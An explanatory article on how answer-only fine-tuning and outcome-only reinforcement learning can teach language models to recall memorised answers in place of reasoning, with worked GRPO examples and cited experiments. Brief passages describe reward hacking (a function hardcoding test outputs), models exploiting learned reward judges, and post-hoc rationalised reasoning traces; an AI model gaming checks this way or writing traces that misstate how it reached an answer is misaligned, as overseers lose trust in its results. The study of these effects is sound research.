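# Answer shortcuts from fine-tuning on final answers, and what outcome-only reinforcement learning does to them

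## Fine-tuning on answers, rewards for correctness, and what counts as a shortcut

A large language model first learns to predict text during pretraining. Developers usually then add two stages to make it good at problems with definite answers. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce given responses to given prompts. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own responses, and training makes the better-scoring ones more probable. An answer shortcut is a way to reach the correct answer without the reasoning the task is meant to train. The simplest example is recalling a memorised answer. Fine-tuning can teach the model such a shortcut, and a reward that depends only on the final answer then rewards recall as much as reasoning.

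### One problem, two training examples

Much of the research on this subject uses GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems with written solutions, which Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) released in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. One of its shortest problems, which *Tandem Training for Language Models* (2025) reprints, is about a woman buying lettuce. A developer can turn this problem into a training example in two ways.

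| | Prompt | Target |
|---|---|---|
| With the rationale | Julie spends 8 dollars on green lettuce and 6 dollars on red. Both cost 2 dollars a pound. How many pounds does she buy? | The lettuce costs 8 + 6 = 14 dollars. Julie buys 14 / 2 = 7 pounds. Answer: 7 |
| Answer only | (the same) | Answer: 7 |

The rationale is the written working between question and answer. SFT adjusts the model's parameters, $\theta$, so that the target becomes more probable after the prompt. For a question $q$, a rationale $r$ and an answer $a$, Pang, Cao and Luo (2025), in *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, give an objective that amounts to

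$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(r, a \mid q)\big],$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model assigns to a piece of text. By the chain rule of probability this splits into $\log \pi_\theta(r \mid q) + \log \pi_\theta(a \mid q, r)$. The model learns to write the working, and it learns to write 7 once "14 / 2" is already on the page.

Answer-only fine-tuning removes $r$ from the objective, leaving $\log \pi_\theta(a \mid q)$. Training then raises the probability of 7 immediately after the question. The network could achieve this by doing the arithmetic internally or by storing a link between Julie's lettuce and the number 7, and the objective has no term that distinguishes the two.

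Developers train on answers alone mostly because rationales cost money. Pang and colleagues wanted a model to decide whether two figures in a company report refer to the same fact. They collected 110,000 labelled examples. Eight professional annotators wrote rationales for 10,000 of them, and two financial experts checked those rationales. The other 100,000 examples had only an answer, and they treat fine-tuning on those as the standard SFT baseline.

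### Rewarding the final answer

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains on questions with known answers, which a program can check, and needs no rationales. Lambert's textbook on the later stages of training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of summing the primes below 20. The model writes out its working and puts the final number in a box. A simple pattern match extracts 77, and the response earns a reward of 1. The match works "regardless of how the model arrived at it", which is convenient for engineering but also means that a shortcut to the right answer earns the full reward.

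The model then has to learn from those scores. A common algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced with a trained reward model as the scorer; in RLVR a rule takes that model's place. GRPO samples a group of $G$ responses, or rollouts, to the same question. Each rollout $i$ receives a reward $r_i$, here 0 or 1, and the algorithm converts it into an advantage:

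$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Suppose the model answers the lettuce problem eight times and gets 7 twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If seven of the eight were correct, each correct rollout would get about +0.38 and the wrong one about −2.65. Each rare success or failure therefore has a large effect on the update. When all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every numerator is zero and the question contributes nothing. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes that, in general, the update depends on the spread of rewards within a group, regardless of how many rollouts were wrong.

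The last step changes the parameters, by maximising

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\right].$$

The ratio $\rho_i$ is the probability of rollout $i$ under the current model divided by its probability under the version that sampled it. A positive advantage favours a higher ratio and a negative advantage favours a lower one, while clipping removes the incentive to change the model much based on one batch. In the outcome-supervised form that *DeepSeekMath* describes, every token in a rollout has the same advantage, so a muddled sentence in the middle of a correct response is reinforced as strongly as the line that states the answer.

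The final term is the KL penalty. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's distribution over responses has moved from that of a reference model, often the one that reinforcement learning started from, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is usually used to stop the model from drifting into strange text. But if SFT has already taught the starting model to recall answers, the penalty also discourages moving away from that habit. How much this matters depends on $\beta$. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04, while *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) drops the penalty.

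The best-known recipe of this kind comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning with no SFT beforehand, using 16 sampled responses per question and $\beta$ at 0.001. Every 400 steps, the developers replaced the reference model with a copy of the current model, which let training move even further from the starting model. The reward gave equal weight to accuracy and to a format reward for putting the reasoning between designated tags. DeepSeek didn't use learned judges of the reasoning because its researchers had found that models learn to exploit them during long training runs, and because retraining the judges takes a lot of compute.

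Most of the replications in the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also reward both accuracy and format, though a few, such as Xiaomi's MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, reward accuracy alone. A format reward makes the written reasoning, or reasoning trace, easy to find but puts no condition on its content, so a recipe that includes one still counts as outcome-only reinforcement learning. If anything, it rewards a model that already has the answer for filling the space with some text.

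### A correct answer by the wrong route

The word "shortcut" has an earlier use in machine learning. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) use it for decision rules that score well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. For example, an image classifier recognises cows only when they stand on grass. A pneumonia detector does well on X-rays from familiar hospitals because it has learned to identify the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, and pneumonia is more common at some hospitals than at others. Their classroom example is an imaginary student, Bob, who memorises a history chapter the night before a test and outscores Alice, who understands it.

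Their taxonomy defines shortcuts more strictly than the example of Bob suggests. They call it overfitting when a rule works on the training examples but fails on fresh examples of the same kind. A shortcut still works on those fresh examples and fails only when the test differs systematically from the training data. Merely recalling "7" is therefore overfitting, since it doesn't help with the next lettuce problem. A habit of guessing from the style of a question, or from the look of the multiple-choice options, would be a shortcut.

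This distinction matters less for reinforcement learning, because the reward comes from the training questions themselves, where both kinds of rule earn reward. "Answer shortcut" therefore covers both here. A model can also pass an ordinary benchmark by recall if the benchmark's questions were in its training data.

A short response doesn't prove that a model took a shortcut, since a capable model may add 8 and 6 and halve the result without writing out the steps. Changing the numbers helps distinguish this silent reasoning from memorization. If Julie spends 10 dollars on green lettuce instead of 8, the correct answer changes from 7 to 8, but a model that had only memorized the original problem would probably still answer 7. The test is less conclusive for large models on easy problems, because a model may have memorized the old answer and also be able to work out the new one.

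Answer shortcuts need a different fix from reward hacking, in which a model exploits a fault in the grading, although people often group the two together. In Lambert's example of reward hacking, a programming task asks for a function that returns Fibonacci numbers and tests it on the inputs 0, 1 and 10. A function that returns 0, 1 and 55 for those inputs and nonsense for all others would pass. The checker is at fault, and more tests would expose the wrong outputs. An answer shortcut produces a correct final answer, so a stricter check of that answer can't detect it. Cobbe and colleagues encountered a version of this problem in 2021, when they trained a second model to judge solutions and labelled each training solution by its final answer alone. Some solutions, which the researchers called false positives, reached the right number through flawed reasoning.

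*To Reason or to Fabricate* (Lin, Zhang and Feng, 2026) includes a medical question that asks which medium would grow the bacterium causing a four-year-old's violent coughing fits. The child has whooping cough, and the correct answer is Regan-Lowe medium. A model trained with SFT and then standard reinforcement learning chose that answer, so a checker that compares options would give it full marks. In its trace, however, the model misidentified the bacterium as *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, attributed the toxin mechanism of whooping cough to it, and described Regan-Lowe as a medium for isolating *Pseudomonas*.

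Lin and colleagues read the trace as a post-hoc rationalisation, in which the model writes reasoning to fit an answer it already holds, in this case a memorised one. They may be right, but one trace is weak evidence. The question came from the validation split, so the model may not have seen it in fine-tuning. The model could also have produced the same text from a loose association between the symptoms and the medium, or after a lucky guess among the five options.

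Post-hoc rationalisation and bad reasoning can also occur separately. A model might recall 7 and then write a flawless derivation that had no effect on the answer. Or it might work out the answer through its written steps, make two errors, and still reach 7 because the errors cancel.

### How a model meets the same problem twice

A model can recall only what it has already seen. Lin and colleagues call it Pre-RL data overlap when reinforcement-learning prompts also appear in the model's earlier training data, from either pretraining or SFT. Developers sometimes create this overlap openly. *DeepSeekMath* took its about 144,000 reinforcement-learning questions from its own SFT data. Those SFT examples included written reasoning, so this was not answer-only fine-tuning, but the model saw the same questions in both stages.

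SFT also uses problems made for reinforcement learning. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) takes its SFT prompts from several public sets, including Big-Math, which was designed for reinforcement learning. Good problems with checkable answers are scarce, so researchers often reuse the same ones. Pretraining is the hardest stage to inspect because few developers publish the text they use.

Lin and colleagues traced four widely used families of reinforcement-learning data back to their sources.

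| Reinforcement-learning data | Sources, according to Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|
| SimpleRL-Zoo | Training splits of GSM8K and MATH |
| Big-Math | MATH, GSM8K, AMC and AIME, AoPS |
| DeepScaleR | AIME 1984–2023, AMC up to 2023, Omni-MATH |
| NuminaMath family (OpenR1-Math-220k, Skywork-OR1) | AoPS, MATH, GSM8K, AMC and AIME |

MATH contains competition problems much harder than those in GSM8K, and Omni-MATH contains olympiad-level problems. AMC and AIME are American school competitions, and AoPS is the Art of Problem Solving, an online community where people post competition problems and solutions. GSM8K, MATH, AMC and AIME are each a source for three of the four rows. A developer who fine-tunes on NuminaMath and then runs reinforcement learning on Big-Math is reusing many of the same problems.

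Those two are more closely related than they appear in the table. *Big-Math* (2025) reports taking six of NuminaMath's nine sources directly, including roughly 150,000 synthetic grade-school problems. Still, a common source is only a rough guide to how many items two sets share, because problems may be filtered out or rewritten. *Big-Math* kept 3,254 of GSM8K's 7,473 training problems and rewrote some 47,000 multiple-choice questions as open ones. A model that had memorised the letter of the right option would get little help from it on the rewritten version.

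The lineage shows that overlap is likely, but finding out whether a particular model has memorised a particular item requires testing that model. Lin and colleagues cite one such test, in which a Qwen model completed many MATH problems word for word. In their own experiment, they created overlap deliberately by fine-tuning mostly on bare answers before reinforcement learning on the same questions. Natural overlap is usually milder in one respect, because GSM8K and MATH circulate with full solutions, so a model that was pretrained on them could learn the working along with the answer.

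## What a model learns from answers without the working

SFT trains a model one token at a time, a token being a word, a number or a piece of one. It minimises a loss, which is the negative log-probability of each target token given everything before it. With a rationale in the target, the loss has two parts:

$$L_{\text{worked}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|r|}\log \pi_\theta(r_t \mid q, r_{<t}) \;-\; \sum_{s=1}^{|a|}\log \pi_\theta(a_s \mid q, r, a_{<s}).$$

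Here $r_t$ is the $t$-th token of the rationale and $a_s$ the $s$-th token of the answer. For a bare answer, only this remains:

$$L_{\text{answer}}(\theta) = -\sum_{s=1}^{|a|}\log \pi_\theta(a_s \mid q, a_{<s}).$$

If each word, number and symbol counts as one token, the worked solution to the lettuce problem has 22 tokens and the bare target, "Answer: 7", has three. The word "Answer" and the colon are the same in every example, so the model soon predicts them almost perfectly. Nearly all of the remaining loss then comes from the 7, and so does nearly all of the gradient, which determines how training changes the parameters.

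If the model gives 7 a probability of $p$, the loss on that token is $-\log p$, and the gradient raises the network's score for 7 in proportion to $1-p$. At $p = 0.1$, the loss is 2.30 and $1-p$ is 0.9. At $p = 0.99$, both are about 0.01, and training on this problem has nearly stopped. It stops at the same probability whether the model does the arithmetic or has memorised the answer, so a model that memorises the 7 early learns little more from the example.

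In the worked version, the final 7 repeats the 7 from the line before, so the model can copy it. Most of the gradient comes from the working, such as the 14 that follows "8 + 6 =". A model can memorise the working too, but many of its tokens are the result of a small step that other problems share.

### Three routes to a low answer loss

A model can raise the probability of an answer given without working by memorizing the individual example, using a surface cue, or computing the answer internally. A surface cue is any feature of the question that predicts the answer without determining it. For example, a model might learn that questions like "how many pounds does she buy?" usually have single-digit answers. These three methods should produce different results when the problem changes.

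| | Same problem again | Same problem, reworded | New problem of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of the item | Correct | Correct if the new wording still triggers the memory | No better than a guess |
| Surface cue | Correct where the cue fits | Correct if the cue survives the rewording | Correct as often as the cue happens to hold |
| Internal computation | Correct if the problem is short enough | Correct unless the model misreads it | About as good as on the training problems, and worse with more steps |

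One network can use all three routes, even on the same question, so overall accuracy rarely shows which one it used. Higher accuracy on repeated problems than on new ones suggests memorization. Relying on a cue should also produce a pattern in the errors, such as too many single-digit answers.

Cobbe and colleagues trained models called verifiers to judge solutions, and these models appear to have memorised answers. A verifier that has memorised that a problem's answer is 7 can approve any solution ending in 7 without using the working. The verifiers gave no benefit on small training sets, and the researchers believed this was because they overfit to the correct answers faster than they learned what sound reasoning looks like. A verifier that judged each solution only at the end soon showed signs of overfitting, while one that judged after every token learned more slowly but eventually performed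 better.

A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so a model that must answer at once can only do as much calculation as fits in those passes. Writing out steps gives it more passes and lets it use its earlier results as input. How much it can calculate without written steps has to be determined by experiment.

### Direct answers on GSM8K

In the classic comparison, from the GSM8K paper, Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model from the GPT-3 family on full solutions, and it solved 20.6% of the test problems. A model of the same size fine-tuned to output the final answer directly solved 5.2%.

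The test problems were new, so memorizing individual training problems can't have helped much. The 5.2% could come from plausible guesses, arithmetic done without writing steps on the shortest problems (GSM8K problems take two to eight steps), or both. The model trained on solutions also had help during the test. It could write out steps, and a calculator took over whenever it wrote a calculation in a special notation. A model that gives only the answer has no steps in which to use a calculator. Some of the 15-point gap therefore reflects this help rather than anything the model learned.

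Without written steps, newer models do much better than the 2021 model. In *Post-Reasoning*, Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026) told 13 models to state the final answer immediately, with their built-in reasoning modes switched off. Qwen3.5 4B solved 19.3% of GSM8K this way, close to what the 2021 model scored with full solutions and a calculator. Llama-3.1 8B solved 11.5%, Qwen3.5 27B 46.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 60.6%. On February problems from the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, which need much longer solutions, the last three solved only 1.4%, 8.4% and 10.8%.

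A limit on internal computation would produce that drop, but the drop is weak evidence because GSM8K has been public since 2021 and the models may have seen its problems in pretraining. Sin and colleagues attribute the strong direct answers on GSM8K to extensive exposure. Better evidence for silent computation comes from earlier work, cited in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), in which models worked out a graph of the required reasoning before generating any text.

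### When a cue is available

A more recent experiment by Pang and colleagues, on financial reports, shows how training on bare answers can look fine on familiar data. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B separately on each part of their training data, all of which came from annual reports. They then tested both models on annual reports and on IPO prospectuses, which companies publish before selling shares to the public. The F1 score penalises both false matches and missed ones.

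| Training data | Annual reports: accuracy / F1 | Prospectuses: accuracy / F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 bare answers | 82.8 / 63.6 | 76.8 / 40.8 |
| 10,000 with rationales | 80.3 / 59.4 | 78.0 / 55.7 |

On annual reports, the familiar kind of document, the answer-only model found 63.0% of the true matches and the model trained on rationales found 60.4%. On prospectuses, the answer-only model fell to 33.8%, while the rationale-trained model fell to 58.2%. The answer-only model had ten times as much training data, which may explain its lead on annual reports but doesn't explain its drop on prospectuses. A cue found only in annual reports would explain both, but this is a guess because Pang and colleagues didn't look for one.

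Whether a model comes to rely on a cue depends a good deal on how many training examples contradict it. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) found that pretrained models such as BERT resisted misleading cues in sentence-comparison tasks by generalising from a few counterexamples. When counterexamples were scarce, the pretrained models did as badly as models trained from scratch.

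Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, planted a misleading pattern in 10% or 90% of the training examples. They fine-tuned three Llama models, of 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, on this data and tested them on broader data. Besides SFT, they used two methods that learn from good and bad responses. DPO compares the responses in pairs, while KTO needs only a good or bad label for each one. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the three models, first with 10% and then 90% of the training data affected.

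| Task and planted pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: solution contains "the", "number" or "in" | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Maths: answer lies between 1 and 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
| Questions on a passage: answer contains a set word | 46.6 → 46.9 | 30.5 → 30.7 | 31.1 → 30.6 |
| Questions on a passage: answer contains a date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
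| Questions on a passage: answer comes late in the passage | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
| Questions on a passage: the reply is "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |
| Instructions: reply uses a three-word vocabulary | 38.5 → 32.9 | 40.1 → 37.1 | 38.4 → 39.9 |

On two further instruction tasks SFT scored zero throughout and the other methods did little better.

The maths data came from GSM8K, and its targets included the working. To force answers into the range from 1 to 5, the researchers added a last step to the question. For example, the answer to one problem about baseball cards was 20, so they added a step dividing it by 20. A model that had learned to guess small numbers would have failed on the normal test, yet SFT scored higher with 90% of the data affected than with 10%. This may be because the working makes the answer nearly certain, so knowing that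 answers tend to be small barely lowers the loss. The pattern that did by far the most damage was the one where the whole target was "No answer", with no working. Producing that target every time lowers the loss on most of the dataset.

Shuieh and colleagues conclude that SFT seems more prone to shortcuts in maths than DPO or KTO. Their results don't really support this, because the gap is just as wide when 10% of the data is affected, and SFT did no worse at 90%. SFT also made three passes over the data, compared with one for DPO and KTO, and used a learning rate several times higher, so it may simply have disrupted the models' existing ability to do the arithmetic.

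### Does SFT memorise?

The title of the paper by Chu and colleagues has become a slogan for the view that SFT itself produces memorisation. They gave an 11-billion-parameter Llama model some initial SFT, then continued with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, using equal computation. In one task, the model is given four playing cards and must combine their values into a formula that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The other task is street navigation, with compass directions in training and left and right in the test. Each task had a text version and an image version.

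| Accuracy under the changed rule (%) | Starting point | After reinforcement learning | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards, images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

The card scores are the share of hands solved, and the navigation scores are the share of single steps that were correct.

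"Memorises" is a loose word for this result. Chu and colleagues define memorisation as the capacity to produce near-exact copies of training examples, but their test measures whether a skill still works when the rule changes. A model that has learned "a king is always 10" can solve hands it has never seen, as long as the rule stays the same. Geirhos and colleagues would call that a shortcut rather than overfitting. Chu and colleagues' definition hardly works for bare answers, because a "7" copied from the training data is the same text as a "7" the model calculated.

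The SFT targets in the card game also leave out most of the reasoning, so they are closer to bare answers than to worked solutions. They list the cards, their values and a formula that works. For an ace, a three, a king and a six, one solution is 3 × 10 − 6 × 1 under the training rule, and one is (13 − 6 + 1) × 3 under the test rule. Finding either takes some trial and error, which the targets don't include.

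Besides its reward, reinforcement learning had the advantage that the model received the checker's verdict and could try again. With ten attempts per hand, it improved by 5.99 points on the changed rule, but with one attempt it improved by only 0.48. To test whether similar material would help SFT, the researchers added earlier mistakes and the checker's messages to its prompts. Performance under the changed rule still fell, which they attributed to "the fundamental nature of SFT training rather than the SFT data". But this experiment only made the prompts more varied, and the target answers still didn't show the search for a solution.

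Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, dispute that conclusion by changing the targets. They trained Qwen models on maths problems and tested them on twelve other kinds of reasoning task. Reinforcement learning raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct written solution per problem did worse. Reinforcement learning, however, had used eight attempts at every problem, so the researchers gave SFT more:

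- about 39,000 correct solutions, matching the number of correct rollouts in the reinforcement-learning run, brought SFT close to the other model;
- adding some 98,000 incorrect ones, to match the total number of rollouts, brought it level;
- taking 90% of this larger set from a model already trained with reinforcement learning and 10% from the stronger Qwen3-14B put SFT ahead.

Their explanation is the variety of solution methods in the data. A language model labelled 138 methods, most of them rare, and larger datasets contained more of the rare ones. The researchers also analyse a one-layer transformer in which each question has $K$ valid methods. SFT generalises to methods that make up at least $1/\log K$ of the training data, but it is right at most half the time on methods that make up less than $1/K$. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also attributes the gap to the training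 data, and tries to close it for vision-language models by filtering what SFT trains on.

SFT by itself may have caught up less than the scores suggest. The best dataset came mostly from a model that reinforcement learning had already improved, so SFT was partly passing on those gains. The scores may also depend on formatting as well as reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with up to ten options, the model trained with SFT on the Qwen3-14B solutions scored 1.1%, far below chance, which suggests that the scoring program often couldn't find an answer in the response.

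Hou and colleagues' result makes it hard to maintain that SFT memorises whatever it trains on, but it concerns full reasoning traces and doesn't carry over to bare answers. Eight sampled solutions to the lettuce problem may use several methods, but every correct bare answer is 7, so only more problems could add variety to a set of bare answers.

Chu and colleagues also started reinforcement learning from a navigation model that SFT had overfitted, with under 1% of its steps correct under the changed rule. Its performance on that rule did not recover, and the model kept following the rule from its training data.

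### Machine-written rationales and masked answers

When a dataset has no human rationales, a model can write them. Pang and colleagues had a large Qwen model do this, using a description of the steps and two human examples. They withheld the correct answer because a model given the answer can produce a "shortcut rationale" that reaches it without proper reasoning. After SFT on 1,000 of these rationales and then reinforcement learning, a smaller model reached an F1 of 83.6 on annual reports, compared with 83.2 with 10,000 human rationales.

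Sin and colleagues keep the answer in the training text but leave it out of the loss. Their models answer first and justify afterwards, so the target for the lettuce problem would be "Answer: 7" followed by an explanation. If $c_1, \dots, c_T$ are the tokens of the explanation, the loss is

$$L_{\text{masked}}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(c_i \mid q, a, c_{<i}).$$

No term in the loss rewards the model for predicting the 7. The mask's stated purpose is to avoid "overfitting to answer prediction itself", and it does remove the direct incentive to memorise. The answer can still improve, because the explanation depends on what the network computed while reading the question and the answer, and the gradient flows back through those computations too.

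The researchers trained ten models this way on about 3,500 maths problems. Accuracy on direct answers rose in 82 of 90 pairings of model and benchmark, compared with untrained models that were simply told to answer. Part of that gain needs no training, since asking untrained models to justify their answer afterwards often helped too. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Mistral Small scored 37.8% with the plain instruction, 40.2% with the request for a justification and 45.2% after training. On GSM8K the same model only went from 29.6% to 30.6%. The main training comparisons vary who writes the explanations but always use the mask, so they don't show how much the mask contributes.

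In the version of masking that worked best, each model wrote its own training explanations after seeing the correct answer, which Pang and colleagues took care to prevent. The model isn't directly trained to recall answers, but it gets a lot of practice justifying an answer it already has, which is an unwanted side effect.

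## What a correctness reward does when recall and reasoning compete

After fine-tuning, a model may answer the lettuce problem by recalling 7 in some attempts and by working the answer out in others. Outcome-only reinforcement learning gives a correct answer the same reward either way, but it can still change how often the model uses each method, because one is usually correct more often than the other.

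### A task with rare worked solutions

Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, study this competition in a deliberately simple task. The model receives $d$ bits, each +1 or −1, and has to give their parity, which here means their product. The training data mix two kinds of example. A long example lists the running product after each bit, so its last number is the answer. A short example gives only the answer. For the bits +1, −1, −1, +1, −1, the two targets are:

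- long: +1, −1, +1, +1, −1
- short: −1

Each step of the long version is easy to learn, because it multiplies the previous result by one more bit. The short version is extremely hard to learn, because flipping any bit flips the answer, so knowing all but one of them gives no hint of the answer. A small transformer could represent the parity function, but researchers believe that learning it from final answers alone takes a number of examples that grows exponentially with $d$.

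Tsilivis and colleagues trained GPT-2-style transformers from scratch to compute the parity of 50 bits, first by ordinary next-token prediction. When the share of long examples, $p$, was 0.75, the model soon wrote out the steps and got every parity right. At $p = 0.25$, after millions of examples, its most probable response was still a short one, with accuracy at chance level, about half. In runs with 25 bits, the switch between these two behaviors came at around $p = 1/3$.

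The model trained at $p = 0.25$ had nevertheless learned the long method. When the researchers sampled from its whole distribution, instead of taking the most probable token each time, about a quarter of its responses were long, and those were correct. The rest were short guesses, which were right half the time, so overall accuracy was $p + (1-p)/2$, or 62.5%.

The threshold of one third comes from choosing tokens one at a time. A long response always begins with the first bit. A short response begins with the answer, which happens to equal the first bit half the time. The first bit is therefore the most probable opening token at any value of $p$. The model then has to continue or stop. Among sequences that open with the first bit, the share of long ones is

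$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)/2} = \frac{2p}{1+p},$$

which is more than half only if $p$ is more than one third. At $p = 0.25$ it is 0.4, so the model writes down the first bit and stops.

### Keeping only the correct samples

The researchers then switched to reinforcement learning. Within a small number of further training sequences, the accuracy of the most probable response rose from chance to 100%, and its length grew from 1 token to 50. They got this result with GRPO and two other algorithms, whether the reward checked only the final answer or also checked any written steps. The exception was STaR, which was unstable at high sampling temperatures with the answer-only reward.

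STaR is the easiest of the three to analyse. It samples responses, keeps those that earn the reward, and fine-tunes the model on them. Before the first round, a fraction $p$ of all samples are long and correct, and a fraction $(1-p)/2$ are short and correct. If the model learns to reproduce the mixture that survives, the new share of long responses is

$$p' = \frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

This is the same expression as before, because short responses again pass a test half the time. Each round doubles the odds of a long response, $p/(1-p)$. A model that starts at $p = 0.25$ reaches 0.40 after one round, which is past the threshold. A model that starts at 0.05 needs four rounds to pass it, moving through 0.10, 0.17 and 0.30 to 0.46.

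Two theorems make this argument precise for a simpler model, a series of linear predictors. The first shows that after a number of next-token prediction steps that grows only polynomially with $d$, the model gives a long, correct response with probability close to $p$ and a short, correct one with probability close to $(1-p)/2$. If the model always outputs its most probable token, it fails when $p$ is below one third and succeeds when $p$ is above it.

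The second theorem concerns STaR training that starts from such a model below the threshold. The share of long responses follows the update above, up to a small error, until the most probable response is long and correct for every input. The number of rounds this takes grows with $\log((1-p)/p)$. Long examples can therefore be rare, provided their share doesn't shrink exponentially as $d$ increases.

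Like a process reward, the reward in the second theorem checks the written steps, but it also accepts a correct bare answer, so it gives no direct advantage to long responses. For a reward that checks only the final answer, the evidence is experimental. In those experiments, reinforcement learning that began too early sometimes made responses longer without teaching the model parity.

### Multiplication and school mathematics

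Parity needs little computation once a model knows the rule, so Tsilivis and colleagues also tested multiplication of 4-, 5- and 7-digit numbers. The long examples showed each step of the grade-school method, and the short ones gave only the product. After next-token prediction on data with few long examples, the model's most probable response was almost always wrong. In several settings where 10% or 25% of the examples were long, reinforcement learning then raised accuracy from about zero to 100%.

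The threshold for multiplication was close to one half instead of one third, probably because the first token determines whether the response is short or long. A short response starts with a special marker, and a long one starts with a digit.

In the hardest setting, 7-digit numbers with 10% long examples, none of the three training runs learned the long method, even after 38 hours of GPU time, and reinforcement learning had no successful reasoning to reinforce.

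The researchers next fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K, with the working removed from 95% of the examples. Its test accuracy levelled off below that of a model trained on full solutions. GRPO, with a reward for correctness and format, quickly closed the gap, even when it started after a single pass through the fine-tuning data. Early in this run the model mostly wrote short responses, and later it wrote full solutions like those in the other 5% of the examples.

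Accuracy then kept rising, and the responses stopped resembling the fine-tuning data. The researchers suggest that the model first recovered the style of its rare worked examples and later drew on solutions from pretraining. On MATH, models fine-tuned with fewer worked examples also gained the most from reinforcement learning, relative to their starting accuracy. This result is harder to interpret because the researchers believe their Llama models had already been trained heavily on MATH before release.

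### When the short answer is memorised

Reinforcement learning displaced the short answers in these experiments because they were much less accurate than the longer ones. A parity guess is right half the time, and a guess at the product of two 5-digit numbers is almost never right. Answer-only fine-tuning can also teach a model short answers that it has memorised, and these are usually correct on the problems they belong to. Tsilivis and colleagues don't analyse that case, but their calculation extends to it easily.

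Suppose the model reasons in a share $p$ of its attempts and is correct in a fraction $a_r$ of those. In the other attempts it takes a short route that is correct in a fraction $a_s$. After one round of keeping the correct samples, the odds of reasoning become

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{a_r}{a_s}.$$

The formula is an instance of Bayes' rule, where $p'$ is the probability that a correct response used reasoning. It also fits the behavioral selection model from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In that model, the patterns that training produces depend on how strongly training selects for them and how likely they were beforehand, much as in Bayesian updating.

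With reasoning in 20% of attempts at the start, two sets of accuracies lead in opposite directions.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers are guesses ($a_r = 1.0$, $a_s = 0.5$) | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Short answers are memorised ($a_r = 0.60$, $a_s = 0.95$) | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

The reward therefore replaces the shortcut with reasoning when reasoning is more accurate, strengthens the shortcut when recall is more accurate, and leaves it unchanged when they are equally accurate. The relevant accuracies are those on the reinforcement-learning problems. A model that has memorised the answers to those problems could lose its reasoning even if it reasons far better than it recalls on new ones.

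The calculation holds both accuracies fixed, though they could change in practice. Reasoning, at 60%, has much more room to improve than recall, at 95%. If training on correct reasoning raised its accuracy above 95%, the trend would reverse. But in the second row of the table, the share of attempts that could provide that training falls from 20% to 6% in three rounds.

The calculation also treats every problem alike. Suppose reasoning is right 60% of the time on all problems, while the short route is right every time on memorised ones and 10% of the time on the rest. The odds of reasoning are multiplied by 0.6 on the memorised problems and by 6 on the others. Both kinds of problem train the same network, so a habit of writing out steps could spread from the unfamiliar problems to the memorised ones, or a habit of recall could spread the other way. The formula can't predict which effect would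 be stronger.

### Recall and reasoning in a group of eight

In GRPO, the same competition takes place within each group of rollouts. Suppose a model attempts the lettuce problem eight times. It recalls the answer 7 in six attempts and reasons in the other two, but makes an arithmetic error in one of those two.

| Method | Rollouts | Correct | Summed advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 6 | 6 | +2.27 |
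| Reasoning | 2 | 1 | −2.27 |

The failed attempt's advantage of −2.65 outweighs the +0.38 for the other reasoned attempt, so the update tends to make recall more common. If both reasoned attempts had been perfect, every advantage would have been zero, and the question would have left the shortcut unchanged.

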